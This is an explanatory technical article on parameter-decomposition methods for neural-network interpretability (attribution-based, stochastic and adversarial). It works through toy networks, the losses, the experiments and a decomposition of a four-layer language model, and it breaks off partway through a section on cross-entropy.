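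The other is an end to feature splitting. Suppose that a layer multiplies a two-dimensional activation by a fixed matrix, and that the activations lie along five directions in the plane. A transcoder can learn one feature for each direction and activate only one at a time. With fifty directions it could learn fifty features, although the layer still applies the same matrix. Splitting the matrix into more pieces doesn't work in the same way. A rank-one piece affects every activation that isn't at right angles to its read direction, so if the pieces sum to the matrix, at most two of the five directions can each be handled by a single piece. The shortest description is one rank-two component that is always active. This is a good argument for layers that only apply a linear map, but a weaker one for layers with a ReLU, which can switch off different weights on different inputs.

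### How the training works

APD starts with $C$ components filled with random numbers, each the size of the entire network. The first of its three losses, for parameter faithfulness, is the squared difference between the target's weights $\theta^*$ and the sum of the components:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \sum_i \Big(\theta^*_i - \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_{c,i}\Big)^2$$

Here $i$ runs over all the weights in the network. APD treats the biases, the constants that a network adds before its activation functions, as one extra component that is always active.

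The second loss, for minimality, requires an estimate of how much each component matters on the current input. Removing the components one by one, let alone in every combination, would take too many runs, so APD uses gradients. It runs the target network forwards, then runs a backward pass for each output to find how fast that output would change if each weight changed slightly. Multiplying these rates by the component's own weights and adding up gives an estimate of the change from removing the whole component. The attribution $A_c$ combines the estimates for all $d$ outputs:

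$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i \frac{\partial f_o(x,\theta^*)}{\partial \theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2}$$

In the eight-weight network, the piece of $W_1$ that feeds the second neuron has weights (1, −1). On the input (3, 1), the gradient of the second output with respect to these weights is (3, 1), so the estimated drop in that output from removing the piece is 3 − 1 = 2. This is correct, because the output falls from 2 to 0. The first output does not change, so the attribution is $\sqrt{(0+4)/2} \approx 1.41$. On the input (1, 3), the ReLU switches the neuron off, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero.

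APD then keeps only the components with the largest attributions, adds them up and runs the network a second time with the resulting weights. It keeps an average of $k$ components per input across a batch, so some inputs can use more components than others. The minimality loss is the distance between the outputs of the two runs, and a second backward pass adjusts the kept components to reduce it. Over many inputs, a component that is slightly more relevant to some kind of input is trained more on it and becomes more specialised. In deeper networks the second run must also match some of the target's hidden activations, because otherwise the components could produce the right output through a different computation.

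The third loss is for simplicity. Rank is a whole number, so gradient descent cannot lower it gradually, and APD penalises a continuous substitute. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces whose read directions are at right angles to one another and whose write directions are too. This is its singular value decomposition, and the sizes of the pieces are its singular values, $\lambda_m$. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. APD instead adds up the values themselves, raised to a power $p$ of at most 1, over all the matrices $l$ in the active components:

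$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}(x) = \sum_{c\ \text{active on}\ x}\ \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

This is a Schatten norm, raised to the power $p$. With $p = 0.9$, the penalty is 1 for a matrix with one singular value of 1 and about 1.46 for a matrix of the same overall size with two singular values of 0.71, so it favours low rank. The penalty also falls whenever a component's weights shrink, even if the rank stays the same.

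The total loss is a weighted sum of the three losses, and the researcher sets the weights. Each training step involves two forward passes and two rounds of backward passes.

### Five features in two dimensions

The first test used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with five features and two dimensions. One matrix $W$, with two rows and five columns, does the compression and, turned on its side, the reconstruction:

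$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

When the features are sparse enough, training arranges the columns of $W$ as a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. Suppose that each column has length one and that only the first feature is present, with strength 1. The two hidden numbers are then simply the first column. The five outputs before the bias and the ReLU are the overlaps of this column with all five:

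$$1,\quad 0.31,\quad -0.81,\quad -0.81,\quad 0.31$$

The ReLU removes the negative numbers, and a bias of −0.31 removes the interference from the two neighbours. The bias also lowers the correct output to 0.69, which a trained network can partly offset with longer columns. If the second feature is present as well, the first reads 1.31 instead of 1, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates.

Each column of $W$ is a natural component. Let $Z^{(1)}$ be the matrix that has the first column of $W$ and zeros everywhere else. When only the first feature is present, the other columns of $W$ multiply zeros, so $Z^{(1)}$ produces the same two hidden numbers as $W$. On the way out it gives 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 before the bias. The bias and the ReLU turn this into 0.69 and four zeros, as they do for $W$. Partial ablation doesn't change the output either, since leaving in a fraction of the second column gives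 at most 0.31, which the bias removes. The five matrices built this way sum to $W$, the network needs one for each feature present, and each has rank one.

Singular value decomposition cannot find these components because it produces at most as many pieces as the rank of the matrix, which is at most two for a matrix with two rows. Each of the two pieces would also serve several features at once. For the pentagon, the two singular values are equal (both about 1.58), so any pair of perpendicular axes works as well as any other. A parameter decomposition can have more pieces than the rank, and it selects them by their effect on the output. Bushnaq and colleagues make the same comparison for their newer method.

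APD found the five columns. Braun and colleagues matched each column of $W$ with the most similar component, and the cosine similarity averaged 0.998. In a larger version, with 40 features and 10 dimensions, it averaged 0.996. However, the components were too short, with average lengths of 0.893 and 0.935 times those of the true columns, respectively. Braun and colleagues suspect that the simplicity penalty, which rewards small weights, conflicts with the need to reproduce the output. They also suspect that interference causes each component to pick up small amounts of the others' columns.

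The five-feature version was so brittle to train that the attributions had to be taken from the components' own network instead of the target's, a change that did not help elsewhere. The paper's explanation is that five features are crowded into two dimensions. The larger version was easier to train.

A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread supports reading the columns as mechanisms, pointing out that the toy model can be seen either as a way of storing features or as a set of very simple circuits in superposition, each copying one input to one output. But because every mechanism here belongs to exactly one feature, the test can't show whether APD finds mechanisms that are not features. Filan raised this worry, and Sharkey shared it, saying that toy networks with known true features are easier to build than ones with known true computations.

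Sharkey suggested a better test that puts a fixed matrix between the compression and the expansion. The network would use all of this matrix on every input, so it should appear as one component. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) ran such a test with an identity matrix, which leaves the activations unchanged. APD failed to find the right components, but the paper's new method succeeded. APD therefore did not confirm the argument about feature splitting, though the argument may still be right.

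### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

The second toy network has to compute as well as store. It has 100 inputs, each of which is zero 99% of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. For each input $x_i$ it should output $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$. A direct path carries $x_i$ to the output, so the network's single layer of 50 neurons must supply the 100 ReLU functions. The trained network spreads each function over several neurons, which also serve other functions. This works better than dedicating one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignoring the rest, but the outputs are still inexact. For example, when one input is 1 and the rest are zero, the output that should be 2 is about 1.6. Braun and colleagues call this compressed computation, and they could not establish how far it depends on the inputs being sparse.

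APD started with 130 components because some always "die" during training and never activate again. It learned a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component used the same neurons for its function as the target model did. Removing a random half of the components typically barely changed the output when the components for the present inputs were kept, but the error rose sharply when those were removed too. This tests the stricter requirement that inactive components can be removed in any combination, although random halves are a mild test of it.

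The errors in the first case fell into two groups, one clearly worse than the other. Some components had partly taken on a second function, so removing them caused errors when the input for that function was present.

Much of the difficulty came from choosing $k$. Although one input is present at a time on average, with $k = 1$ some batches contain more inputs than the number of components APD may use, which encourages combining two functions in one component. Braun and colleagues used 1.28 instead. Most batches then had more components than they needed, and APD split some functions across several of them. When they allowed only one component per input after this training, the error was large for several functions. Lowering $k$ to 1 reduced the splitting but produced more components that held two complete functions.

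*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* revised APD's result. The network has one matrix that carries the inputs to the neurons and another that carries the neurons' activations to the output. APD had divided both into about 100 pieces, one per function. The newer method divided the first matrix the same way but treated the second as one component of rank 50 that the network uses whole. The researchers now consider APD's division of the second matrix a mistake caused by a poor choice of $k$. APD's developers had thought that number of pieces plausible, and the initial checks did not expose the error.

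The third experiment repeats the second with the 50 neurons divided between two layers. APD again found a component for each function. These components included weights from both layers, so a method that treats layers separately could not have found them. But the decomposition had more flaws than in the second experiment, and more components served two functions. Restricting each component to rank one in every layer nearly eliminated both problems, because a rank-one matrix cannot represent two of these functions.

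Braun and colleagues also built a two-layer network by hand that sums as many as four wave-shaped functions, each with its own ten neurons and a switch that turns it on. This network should have been easy to decompose, since the functions share no neurons, but small changes in the method's settings led to very different results. They describe the decomposition they present as cherry-picked from many runs. Its components mostly match the four functions, though some contain weights that the network doesn't have.

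### Memory, k and gradients

When Apollo Research announced APD, it said the method was too sensitive to its settings to use on large language models. The memory and compute it needs would alone have ruled that out. Every component is as large as the network, so $C$ components take $C$ times the memory. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has about 28 million weights outside its embedding table, so storing its roughly 10,000 pieces as full-size components would take about 280 billion numbers. The attributions also need a backward pass for each output, and that model has 50,277 outputs, one for each token in its vocabulary. Braun and colleagues thought that random sampling might reduce this to a single pass. They also expected real mechanisms to have low rank, which would save memory, and pointed out that training sparse dictionaries for every layer of a network takes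 a lot of compute too.

Sensitivity to $k$ is a more basic problem because the right value is the number of mechanisms the network uses on a typical input, which is one of the things the decomposition is supposed to reveal. Sharkey told Filan that in the toy experiments, the researchers searched for a value that produced the mechanisms they already knew were there. The experiments are therefore evidence that the correct decomposition scores well under APD's criteria, but not that APD would find it in a network nobody understands.

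The attributions can also be wrong, because a gradient describes the effect of a small change and ablation is a large one. If an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one token, slightly changing its parameters does almost nothing, so the parameters appear unimportant, but removing them could redirect the head entirely.

The same thing can happen in the eight-weight network. On the input (1, 3), its second neuron is off. Suppose a decomposition puts the neuron's two weights, 1 and −1, in separate components. Both get an attribution of zero, because a small change to either weight leaves the neuron off. But if we remove only the component with the −1, the neuron receives 1 and switches on, and the second output rises from 0 to 1. APD would not detect this mistake, because it would drop both components together, which leaves the output correct. Removing components by random amounts,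 as the next method does, would reveal the mistake.

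## Stochastic parameter decomposition

In June 2025 Bushnaq and colleagues, who had all worked on attribution-based parameter decomposition, published stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which does not use attributions. SPD tests whether a piece of the network matters on an input by removing it. A piece is unimportant if one can remove any amount of it, along with any amount of the other unimportant pieces, without changing the output. SPD looks for a way to split the weights that makes as many pieces as possible unimportant on each input.

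### Rank-one subcomponents

SPD splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices, which the researchers call subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top$$

Here $v_c$ is the read direction of subcomponent $c$ and $u_c$ is its write direction. The researcher chooses $C$, the number of subcomponents, which may exceed the rank of the matrix, as in APD. A subcomponent consists of two vectors, whereas an APD component has as many parameters as the whole network. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model in 2026, they started with 38,912 subcomponents, which contain at most 150 million numbers in total, a tiny fraction of what APD would need.

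SPD has no simplicity loss because each subcomponent is a rank-one piece of a single matrix, which is already about as simple as a piece can be. A mechanism that has a higher rank or spans several layers is therefore split into several subcomponents that the network needs on the same inputs, and these must be grouped afterwards.

### Causal importance and the mask

On each input, every subcomponent has a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1. If $g$ is 1, the network needs all of the subcomponent. If $g$ is 0.2, one can scale the subcomponent down to 20% of its strength without changing the output, and if $g$ is 0, one can delete it. To test a set of importances, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

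$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each subcomponent. With $g = 0.2$ and $r = 0.5$, the mask is 0.6. With $g = 1$ the mask is always 1, and with $g = 0$ it can be anything from 0 to 1. The importances are right if the masked network gives the original output for every possible choice of the random numbers. There are infinitely many choices, so SPD tries a new one at each training step.

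This test catches the mistake that APD missed in the eight-weight network, where a bad decomposition puts the second neuron's two weights in separate pieces and treats both as unimportant on the input (1, 3). Under random masks $r_1$ and $r_2$, the neuron receives $r_1 - 3r_2$. The output is wrong whenever this is positive, which happens in one draw out of six. Raising the importance of the second piece to one third is enough to prevent the error, because the neuron then receives at most 1 − 1 = 0.

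The definition doesn't always give a unique answer. Suppose two subcomponents do the same job and either would be enough. Training has to give at least one of them some importance, since some draws would otherwise remove both, but which one is arbitrary.

### Why the masks are random

Scaling every subcomponent down to exactly $g$ would be simpler, but it would allow the loophole of the unrelated expert networks. The explanatory post *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* shows how this loophole could permit an incorrect decomposition of the $2 \times 2$ identity matrix. The correct decomposition has two subcomponents, and the network needs both on almost every input.

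Suppose that the inputs to this matrix always lie along one of the five pentagon directions $f_1, \dots, f_5$, each of length one. The cheating decomposition has a subcomponent $f_i f_i^\top$ for each direction. On the input $f_1$, the first subcomponent alone returns $f_1$, so the network appears to need one subcomponent instead of two. The five add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix, which violates parameter faithfulness, but two "filler" subcomponents that add up to −1.5 times the identity fix the sum. If training always removes the fillers completely, they don't affect the output. But the decomposition describes a lookup table that the network doesn't contain, and whatever predicts the importances has to choose the right entry.

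Random masks reveal the fillers because masking changes the output. For example, if the fillers are half on while the four other direction pieces are off, the output shrinks to a quarter of $f_1$. In other draws it is too long or points the wrong way. The errors cancel out on average, but the loss counts the error of each draw, and the root-mean-square error is 0.56 for an activation of length one. The correct decomposition has no error because both of its subcomponents have an importance of 1 and stay fully on.

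Randomness also helps training. APD adjusted only the components it selected for an input, so a component it wrongly left out got no signal to correct the mistake. In SPD, even a subcomponent with zero importance is usually partly on, so it can still be trained.

However, one random draw is a weak test of a large decomposition. Even with only 20 unimportant subcomponents, all 20 masks fall below one half about once in a million draws. If a rare combination of removals would ruin the output, training may never sample it. The next method in the series therefore searches for harmful masks.

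### Predicting the importances

Measuring the true importances by experiment would take far too many runs, so SPD trains a tiny network for each subcomponent to predict them. The network's input is a single number, $v_c \cdot a$, which measures how much of the activation vector $a$ entering the matrix lies along the read direction. The network has one hidden layer, with 16 neurons in most of the experiments, and clips its output to between 0 and 1.

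In sparse dictionary learning, if detecting a feature in the activations takes a very complicated encoder, the network may not represent that feature. Bushnaq and colleagues think that SPD, by contrast, should be compatible with any method of predicting importances. The predictor only sets the lowest value that each mask may take, and the random masks make it hard for the predictor to do part of the network's computation the way it does in the lookup-table example.

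### The four losses

SPD trains the subcomponents and the predictors together on a weighted sum of four losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}$$

- *Faithfulness* is the same squared difference as in APD, averaged over the weights. On its own it would accept any split with the right total, including a singular value decomposition.
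- *Stochastic reconstruction* measures how far the output moves when SPD masks all the matrices at once. On its own it would accept an importance of 1 for everything, so that the masks never remove anything. It would also accept weights quite unlike the original ones, provided that they gave the same output.
- *Layerwise reconstruction* masks one matrix at a time and leaves the others as they were, which gives a less noisy signal. It has the same loophole of setting every importance to 1, and it never tests removals in two matrices together.
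- *Minimality* adds up $g^p$ over all subcomponents, for some power $p$ above zero. On its own it would accept an importance of zero for everything, whatever the subcomponents did.

The minimality loss penalises importances, not the size of the weights, so it doesn't shorten the pieces as APD's simplicity loss may have done. Training may push an importance down from 1 to 0.95, but the subcomponent can keep its full length, because the lower importance only means that one could weaken it by 5%.

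The weight on minimality, $\beta_3$, also replaces APD's $k$, the number of components that APD allowed per input. Bushnaq and colleagues say its exact value matters much less than that of $k$. In an idealised case where inactive mechanisms have no effect on the output, any value above zero would work. In their experiments they had to adjust it somewhat, using values from $3 \times 10^{-3}$ down to $5 \times 10^{-6}$, though other settings also differed between those networks.

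### Why splitting a subcomponent does not pay

A sparse autoencoder with a squared penalty could always lower its loss by splitting features. A feature with a coefficient of 1 adds 1 to the penalty. Two copies of it with coefficients of 0.5 reconstruct the activation equally well and add 0.25 each, or 0.5 in total. Sparse dictionary learning therefore restricts the power in its penalty to at most 1.

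Splitting a subcomponent in half has the opposite effect. If the network needs the whole subcomponent, removing either half changes the output. Each half therefore has an importance of 1, and the penalty rises from 1 to 2. The power $p$ makes no difference, since 1 to any power is 1. The researchers used $p = 2$ for most of their toy networks.

This argument applies only to pieces that the network needs on the same inputs. If each piece served different inputs, every input would need one piece both before and after the split, and the minimality loss would stay the same. The opposite error is therefore also possible, in which one subcomponent holds several mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a theoretical construction in which 64 rank-one circuits share layers 21 neurons wide, with one circuit in use at a time. The circuits fall into groups of eight, and each group sums to a rank-one matrix,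 so the minimality loss gives no reason to separate the circuits within a group. The researchers also saw signs of this error in a language model, where some subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated roles, depending on whether the activation pointed strongly along the read direction or strongly against it.

### Results on toy networks

Bushnaq and colleagues first repeated APD's experiments on superposition. For the network with five features in two dimensions, they started with 20 subcomponents. Five came to match the five columns of the weight matrix, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The average cosine similarity with the columns was 1.000, compared with 0.998 for APD, and the average length was 0.993 times the correct length, compared with 0.893 for APD. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, the average length was 1.010 times the correct length. The results hardly changed with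 the random seed.

They then ran the test that APD failed, which places an identity matrix between the compression and the reconstruction. In the smaller version, SPD found five subcomponents for the first matrix and two for the identity matrix, which has rank two. Those two are not meaningful separately, since many other pairs also add up to the identity. But the network needs both on almost every input, so they belong to one component. SPD did not divide the identity matrix into five pieces, one for each direction, which supports the argument about feature splitting, at least where a layer only applies a linear map. A separate test is needed to see whether this holds in a language model.

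In the compressed computation network, SPD split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one for each input. It had only 100 available, but in deeper versions of the network it started with 400 or 500 and still ended up with one per input. In the output matrix, it found a single component made up of 50 subcomponents that the network uses together.

Nobody knew the right answer for this output matrix in advance. The researchers prefer SPD's answer to APD's because it reproduces the network's computation more cleanly and agrees better with theory. When they set $\beta_3$ too high, SPD, like APD, split the output matrix into about one piece for each function. The importances then fell far below 1 and the reconstruction error rose, so a researcher who didn't know the right answer could still notice the problem. When $\beta_3$ was too low, each input activated several subcomponents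 of the first matrix.

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the announcement by Bushnaq and colleagues objected that this result is uninformative, because it was clear from the start that the first matrix reads 100 inputs, and the method leaves the more interesting output matrix whole. One of the researchers replied that the best a network can do with an output matrix is often to use it as a single linear map, since reading out each function separately would add a lot of noise, and that a good method should then report a single map. The reader also doubted that SPD can find more subcomponents than a matrix has rows or columns, whichever is larger. The researcher was confident that it can, and had seen this in a preliminary test on a tiny language model, but conceded that no toy network in the paper shows it directly.

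The toy network was a poor test of SPD. Its inputs are encoded along 100 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and these directions overlap slightly, so each output also picks up a little of the other inputs. Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025) showed in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that the network's advantage over one that computes only 50 of the functions comes from this mixing. The advantage grows with the amount of mixing and disappears without it. SPD may still have described the network correctly, but the experiment isn't evidence that it can separate computations in superposition.

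The last toy networks spread the neurons over several layers. With 25 neurons in each of two layers, SPD found 100 subcomponents in each input matrix, one for each function. The two output matrices together formed one component of rank 50. For unknown reasons, the subcomponents used the neurons slightly more strongly than the original network did. SPD also succeeded with three layers of 17 neurons and 102 functions, while APD had struggled with networks deeper than two layers. But the results for both the two-layer and three-layer networks varied with the random seed.

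### Small transformers

All these networks process one input at a time, whereas transformers, the networks behind language models, process sequences of tokens. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, published by Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs Smith in November 2025, adapts SPD to sequences. It gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". When the model processes "manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first. But a predictor that receives only a token's activation along one read direction gives both the same importance if they have the same representation. Christensen and Riggs Smith therefore put a minimal attention layer in front of the predictors, so that a subcomponent's importance at one token can depend on the other tokens. On sequences of 1,024 tokens, this slowed training from nine steps per second to six.

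Stochastic Parameter Decomposition tests its method on a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, trained on a copying task. A special token appears once at a random place in a sequence and again at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed its first appearance. The token to be copied must first attend to the special token before it and so be marked as the answer. The final token must then attend to the marked token and copy its identity. Researchers call this two-step circuit an induction head.

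An attention head's query and key matrices determine which tokens it attends to, and its value matrix determines what information it moves. SPD started with 100 subcomponents per matrix. It kept one for each query and key matrix, one for the first layer's value matrix, and 11 for the second layer's value matrix, of which about five were active at the token to be copied. The larger number makes sense because the second layer's value matrix has to distinguish 128 possible tokens, while the first layer's only has to pass on a mark. The output matched the original model's almost perfectly, but the first layer's attention pattern still differed noticeably (KL divergence 0.385), perhaps because most of the attention in that layer is irrelevant to the task.

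The researchers then decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Their predictor reads the whole activation vector at a token but nothing from the other tokens. With so little data, a decomposition can easily reach a trivial solution in which a few new subcomponents in the last layer write "golf" or "basketball" straight to the output and almost every other importance is zero. Christensen and Riggs Smith discouraged this with extra losses that replace a random subset of the layers and leave the rest of GPT-2 intact, so that no replaced layer can rely on the others.

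They found 96 active subcomponents. In the first layer's MLP, the block of neurons that follows the attention heads, two were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Removing the corresponding directions from GPT-2's own weights made it much less likely to predict the correct sport and had little effect on unrelated facts. For Bryant, the effect was largest when they removed one direction for his first name and another for his surname. After the edit, GPT-2 still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods", so the edit affected only the link from the athlete to the sport.

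Earlier work had suggested that such facts lie nearer the middle of a language model, because editing the weights there changes those facts. But when the researchers deleted the entire MLP where an edit works best, the model still gave the right answer on the Bryant example, so the fact can't be stored only there. They couldn't run the same check on the first layer, because GPT-2 stops working without that layer's MLP.

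These results are promising because the edits worked on the original model. But two sentences are too few to show whether the "Woods" subcomponent holds one fact or everything GPT-2 associates with the name. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), Vigouroux and Sharkey later developed a way to decompose only the mechanisms for chosen inputs, adding one large catch-all component to handle all other data. They used it to extract the part of a four-layer language model that processes CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation that decomposing the whole model had taken.

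### Grouping, stability and the predictor's single input

SPD splits individual matrices into subcomponents but does not group those subcomponents into mechanisms. In the toy networks, the researchers could see which ones belonged together because they already knew the mechanisms, so SPD's success with mechanisms that span layers depends partly on that knowledge. A real network needs an algorithm that decides when two subcomponents are part of the same mechanism, which again raises the question of how many bits each description requires.

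Training is steadier than with APD but not yet reliable. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a summary from the company the researchers had joined, reports that SPD is still noticeably sensitive to its settings and that they had tried it only on models where they knew what to look for. For models they don't understand, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest planting a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix in a language model, and checking that SPD returns it as a single component of high rank. This would test the settings without knowledge of the model's own mechanisms.

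Each predictor receives only one number from one layer, which can make a decomposition less sparse than it should be. Take the second neuron of the eight-weight network again, with its weights 1 and −1 in separate subcomponents. The first subcomponent reads only the first input. On (3, 1) the neuron is on and the network needs this subcomponent. On (3, 9) the neuron receives 3 − 9 = −6, so it is off with or without the first subcomponent, as long as the second one stays. But the first subcomponent's predictor receives 3 both times, so it must output the same high importance on (3, 9) that it needs to keep the network's output right on (3, 1). Later layers can also cancel a subcomponent's effect, and the predictor can't detect this either. The researchers proposed giving the predictors information from the whole network, and they replaced the tiny predictors with a larger network when they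 moved on to a language model.

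## Adversarial parameter decomposition of a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq et al., May 2026) presented the first parameter decomposition of a whole language model. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition, is abbreviated VPD because APD already stood for the attribution-based method. VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents, causal importances and masks. The main change is that VPD also searches for the masks that damage the output most, whereas SPD used only random masks.

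### A fault that random masks miss

When the eight-weight network receives the input (3, 3), its second neuron, with weights 1 and −1, gets 3 − 3 = 0. Suppose, as before, that a decomposition puts these two weights in separate pieces and gives both an importance of zero on this input. Removing both pieces changes nothing, because their contributions of +3 and −3 cancel. But removing only the piece with the −1 gives the neuron 3 instead of 0, which raises the network's second output from 0 to 3. It is therefore wrong to give both pieces an importance of zero.

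The neuron receives $3(r_1 - r_2)$ under random masks $r_1$ and $r_2$. The average value of $(r_1 - r_2)^2$ is 1/6, so the average squared error is 9/6 = 1.5. The worst masks, 1 and 0, give a squared error of 9. If 100 such pairs all feed the same output, their random errors mostly cancel and the average squared error is 150. The worst masks give every error the same sign, so the total error is 300 and the squared error is 90,000.

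The size of the error matters because the minimality loss falls when a decomposition marks pieces as unimportant. Training will leave an error in place if the error raises the total loss by less than this reduction, and random masks make the increase look small. When the increase is large enough, training can raise both importances to 1 or merge the two pieces into one that reads along (1, −1). The merged piece contributes zero on the input (3, 3), so removing any amount of it is safe.

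Random masks also rarely remove nearly all of a large model's unimportant subcomponents at once. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition of their language model with the same settings but without the adversarial search. It reproduced the model's predictions much less well than the first when the unimportant subcomponents ran at a small fraction of their strength. In decompositions trained without the search, they could also find masks that made the predictions worse than random masks did.

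### Searching for harmful masks

VPD uses SPD's mask formula, $m = g + (1-g)\,r$, where $g$ is a subcomponent's importance. To find a harmful $r$ for every subcomponent, it runs the masked network, measures the KL divergence from the original output, and uses a backward pass to compute the gradient of the divergence with respect to each $r$. It then moves every $r$ a little in the direction that increases the divergence, clips it to the range from 0 to 1, and repeats. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, so the search can only change the masks of subcomponents whose importance is below 1.

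Starting a new search at every training step would take a lot of compute, so VPD keeps the values of $r$ from one step to the next and updates them three times per step. Training might still leave this long-running search stuck at values that cause only mild damage, so the researchers evaluate a decomposition with new searches that take more steps.

The search also needs limits, because an unrestricted search would rule out decompositions that the researchers regard as correct. Suppose a network computes in superposition, and 100 circuits that an input does not use each add a small error, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1. These errors cancel, but masks that remove only the negative ones leave an error of 5, and every circuit would then count as important.

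This is the same arithmetic as for the cancelling pairs, so damage on a single input could come from either a faulty decomposition or harmless interference. The researchers therefore look for masks that do damage on many inputs. In evaluation, they apply one set of masks to all the texts in a batch. In training, each $r$ belongs to a fixed slot in the batch, and the text in that slot changes at every step. They justify this on practical grounds, since someone who wanted to remove a model's knowledge of biology would apply one mask to every input. That mask is unlikely to match the interference on an unrelated text by accident, but a systematic fault in the decomposition could cause damage on many texts at once.

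### The leftover weights and the five losses

SPD's subcomponents add up to the original weights only approximately. VPD makes the sum exact by defining one extra piece for each matrix, the Delta component, which holds whatever is left over:

$$\Delta = W - \sum_{c} u_c v_c^\top$$

This alone would guarantee little, because any set of subcomponents adds up to the right total if the remainder can be anything. Even the unrelated expert networks in the earlier loophole could be made to add up this way. VPD therefore fixes the importance of $\Delta$ at zero on every input and lets both the random masks and the search scale $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ held anything the model uses, some of these masks would change the output.

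The training objective has five terms, with these weights in the main experiment:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}} + 2\times10^{-4}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + 10^{-4}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + 10^{7}\,\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

- *Adversarial reconstruction* is the KL divergence between the original output and the output under the harmful masks.
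- *Stochastic reconstruction* is the same divergence under random masks. It keeps training from stalling early on and from sacrificing ordinary cases to the worst one.
- *Importance minimality* adds up $g^p$ over all subcomponents, as in SPD.
- *Frequency minimality* charges extra for subcomponents that matter on many tokens, to discourage training from packing several mechanisms into one subcomponent.
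- *The Delta penalty* is the average squared size of the leftover weights.

Both reconstruction losses mask a random selection of the model's matrices at each step. This replaces SPD's layerwise loss, which would take 24 runs per step for this model.

If $s_c$ is the sum of $g^p$ for subcomponent $c$ over all the tokens in a batch, the two minimality terms together are proportional to

$$\sum_c \Big[\, s_c + 0.5\, s_c \log_2(1 + s_c) \Big]$$

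The logarithm makes the penalty larger for one subcomponent that matters on 200 tokens than for two that matter on 100 each. The power $p$ falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 contributes 0.01 to the penalty at $p = 2$ and about 0.4 at $p = 0.4$, so training penalizes small importances only lightly at first and pushes them towards zero by the end.

A single eight-layer transformer replaces SPD's tiny predictors and predicts all the importances. At each token it takes as input the activations entering every matrix, 27,648 numbers in total, and it can look at both earlier and later tokens. Its dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it analyses. Using one transformer with access to all these activations should make it possible to detect when other weights have switched a neuron off, which SPD's predictors could not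 do. But a large trained network now determines which parts of a small one matter, so the method depends heavily on the masks to expose its errors.

Bushnaq and colleagues also found that a bug in SPD's formula allowed importances slightly below zero. SPD had split up an output matrix when the weight on minimality was too high, and fixing the bug removed most of that splitting.

### From 38,912 subcomponents to 205

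The researchers trained their own target model on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. It is an ordinary transformer with 768-dimensional activations and four layers, each with six attention heads and 3,072 neurons. They decomposed 28 million of its 67 million parameters, leaving out only the embedding table. These 28 million form 24 matrices. Each layer has query, key, value and output matrices for attention, one matrix leading into the neurons and one leading out.

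Each layer started with 9,728 subcomponents, or 38,912 in total. Most had died by the end of training, meaning their average importance was below one in a million.

| Layer | Subcomponents at the start | Alive at the end | Used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

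The model uses an average of 205 subcomponents per token, or 2.1% of those alive. That is eight or nine per matrix, although most of the matrices could have a rank as high as 768. Each subcomponent consists of two vectors with at most 3,840 numbers in total, so 205 subcomponents contain fewer than 800,000 numbers, under 3% of the 28 million weights.

These figures fit the assumption of sparse use, but the count of 205 is not a direct measurement, because a different weight on importance minimality would have given a different count and a different loss of accuracy. The researchers list this weight among the method's most sensitive settings. When it is too high, the reconstruction collapses, and when it is too low, too many subcomponents are active on each input.

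The model has 12,288 neurons but only 9,972 live subcomponents. This is fewer than one might expect, because much of the argument for decomposing weights was that networks compute more things than they have neurons. The model may have fewer mechanisms than neurons, since several subcomponents can belong to one mechanism, or some subcomponents may still hold more than one mechanism. There are signs of the latter. For example, one subcomponent that matters when the model reads "princess" responds to female names and text about women, but also to scientific passages.

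### How much of the model the subcomponents recover

Cross-entropy, the usual measure of a language model's accuracy, is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. The target model's cross-entropy of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of about 6.7%, and 3.02 corresponds to about 4.9%.

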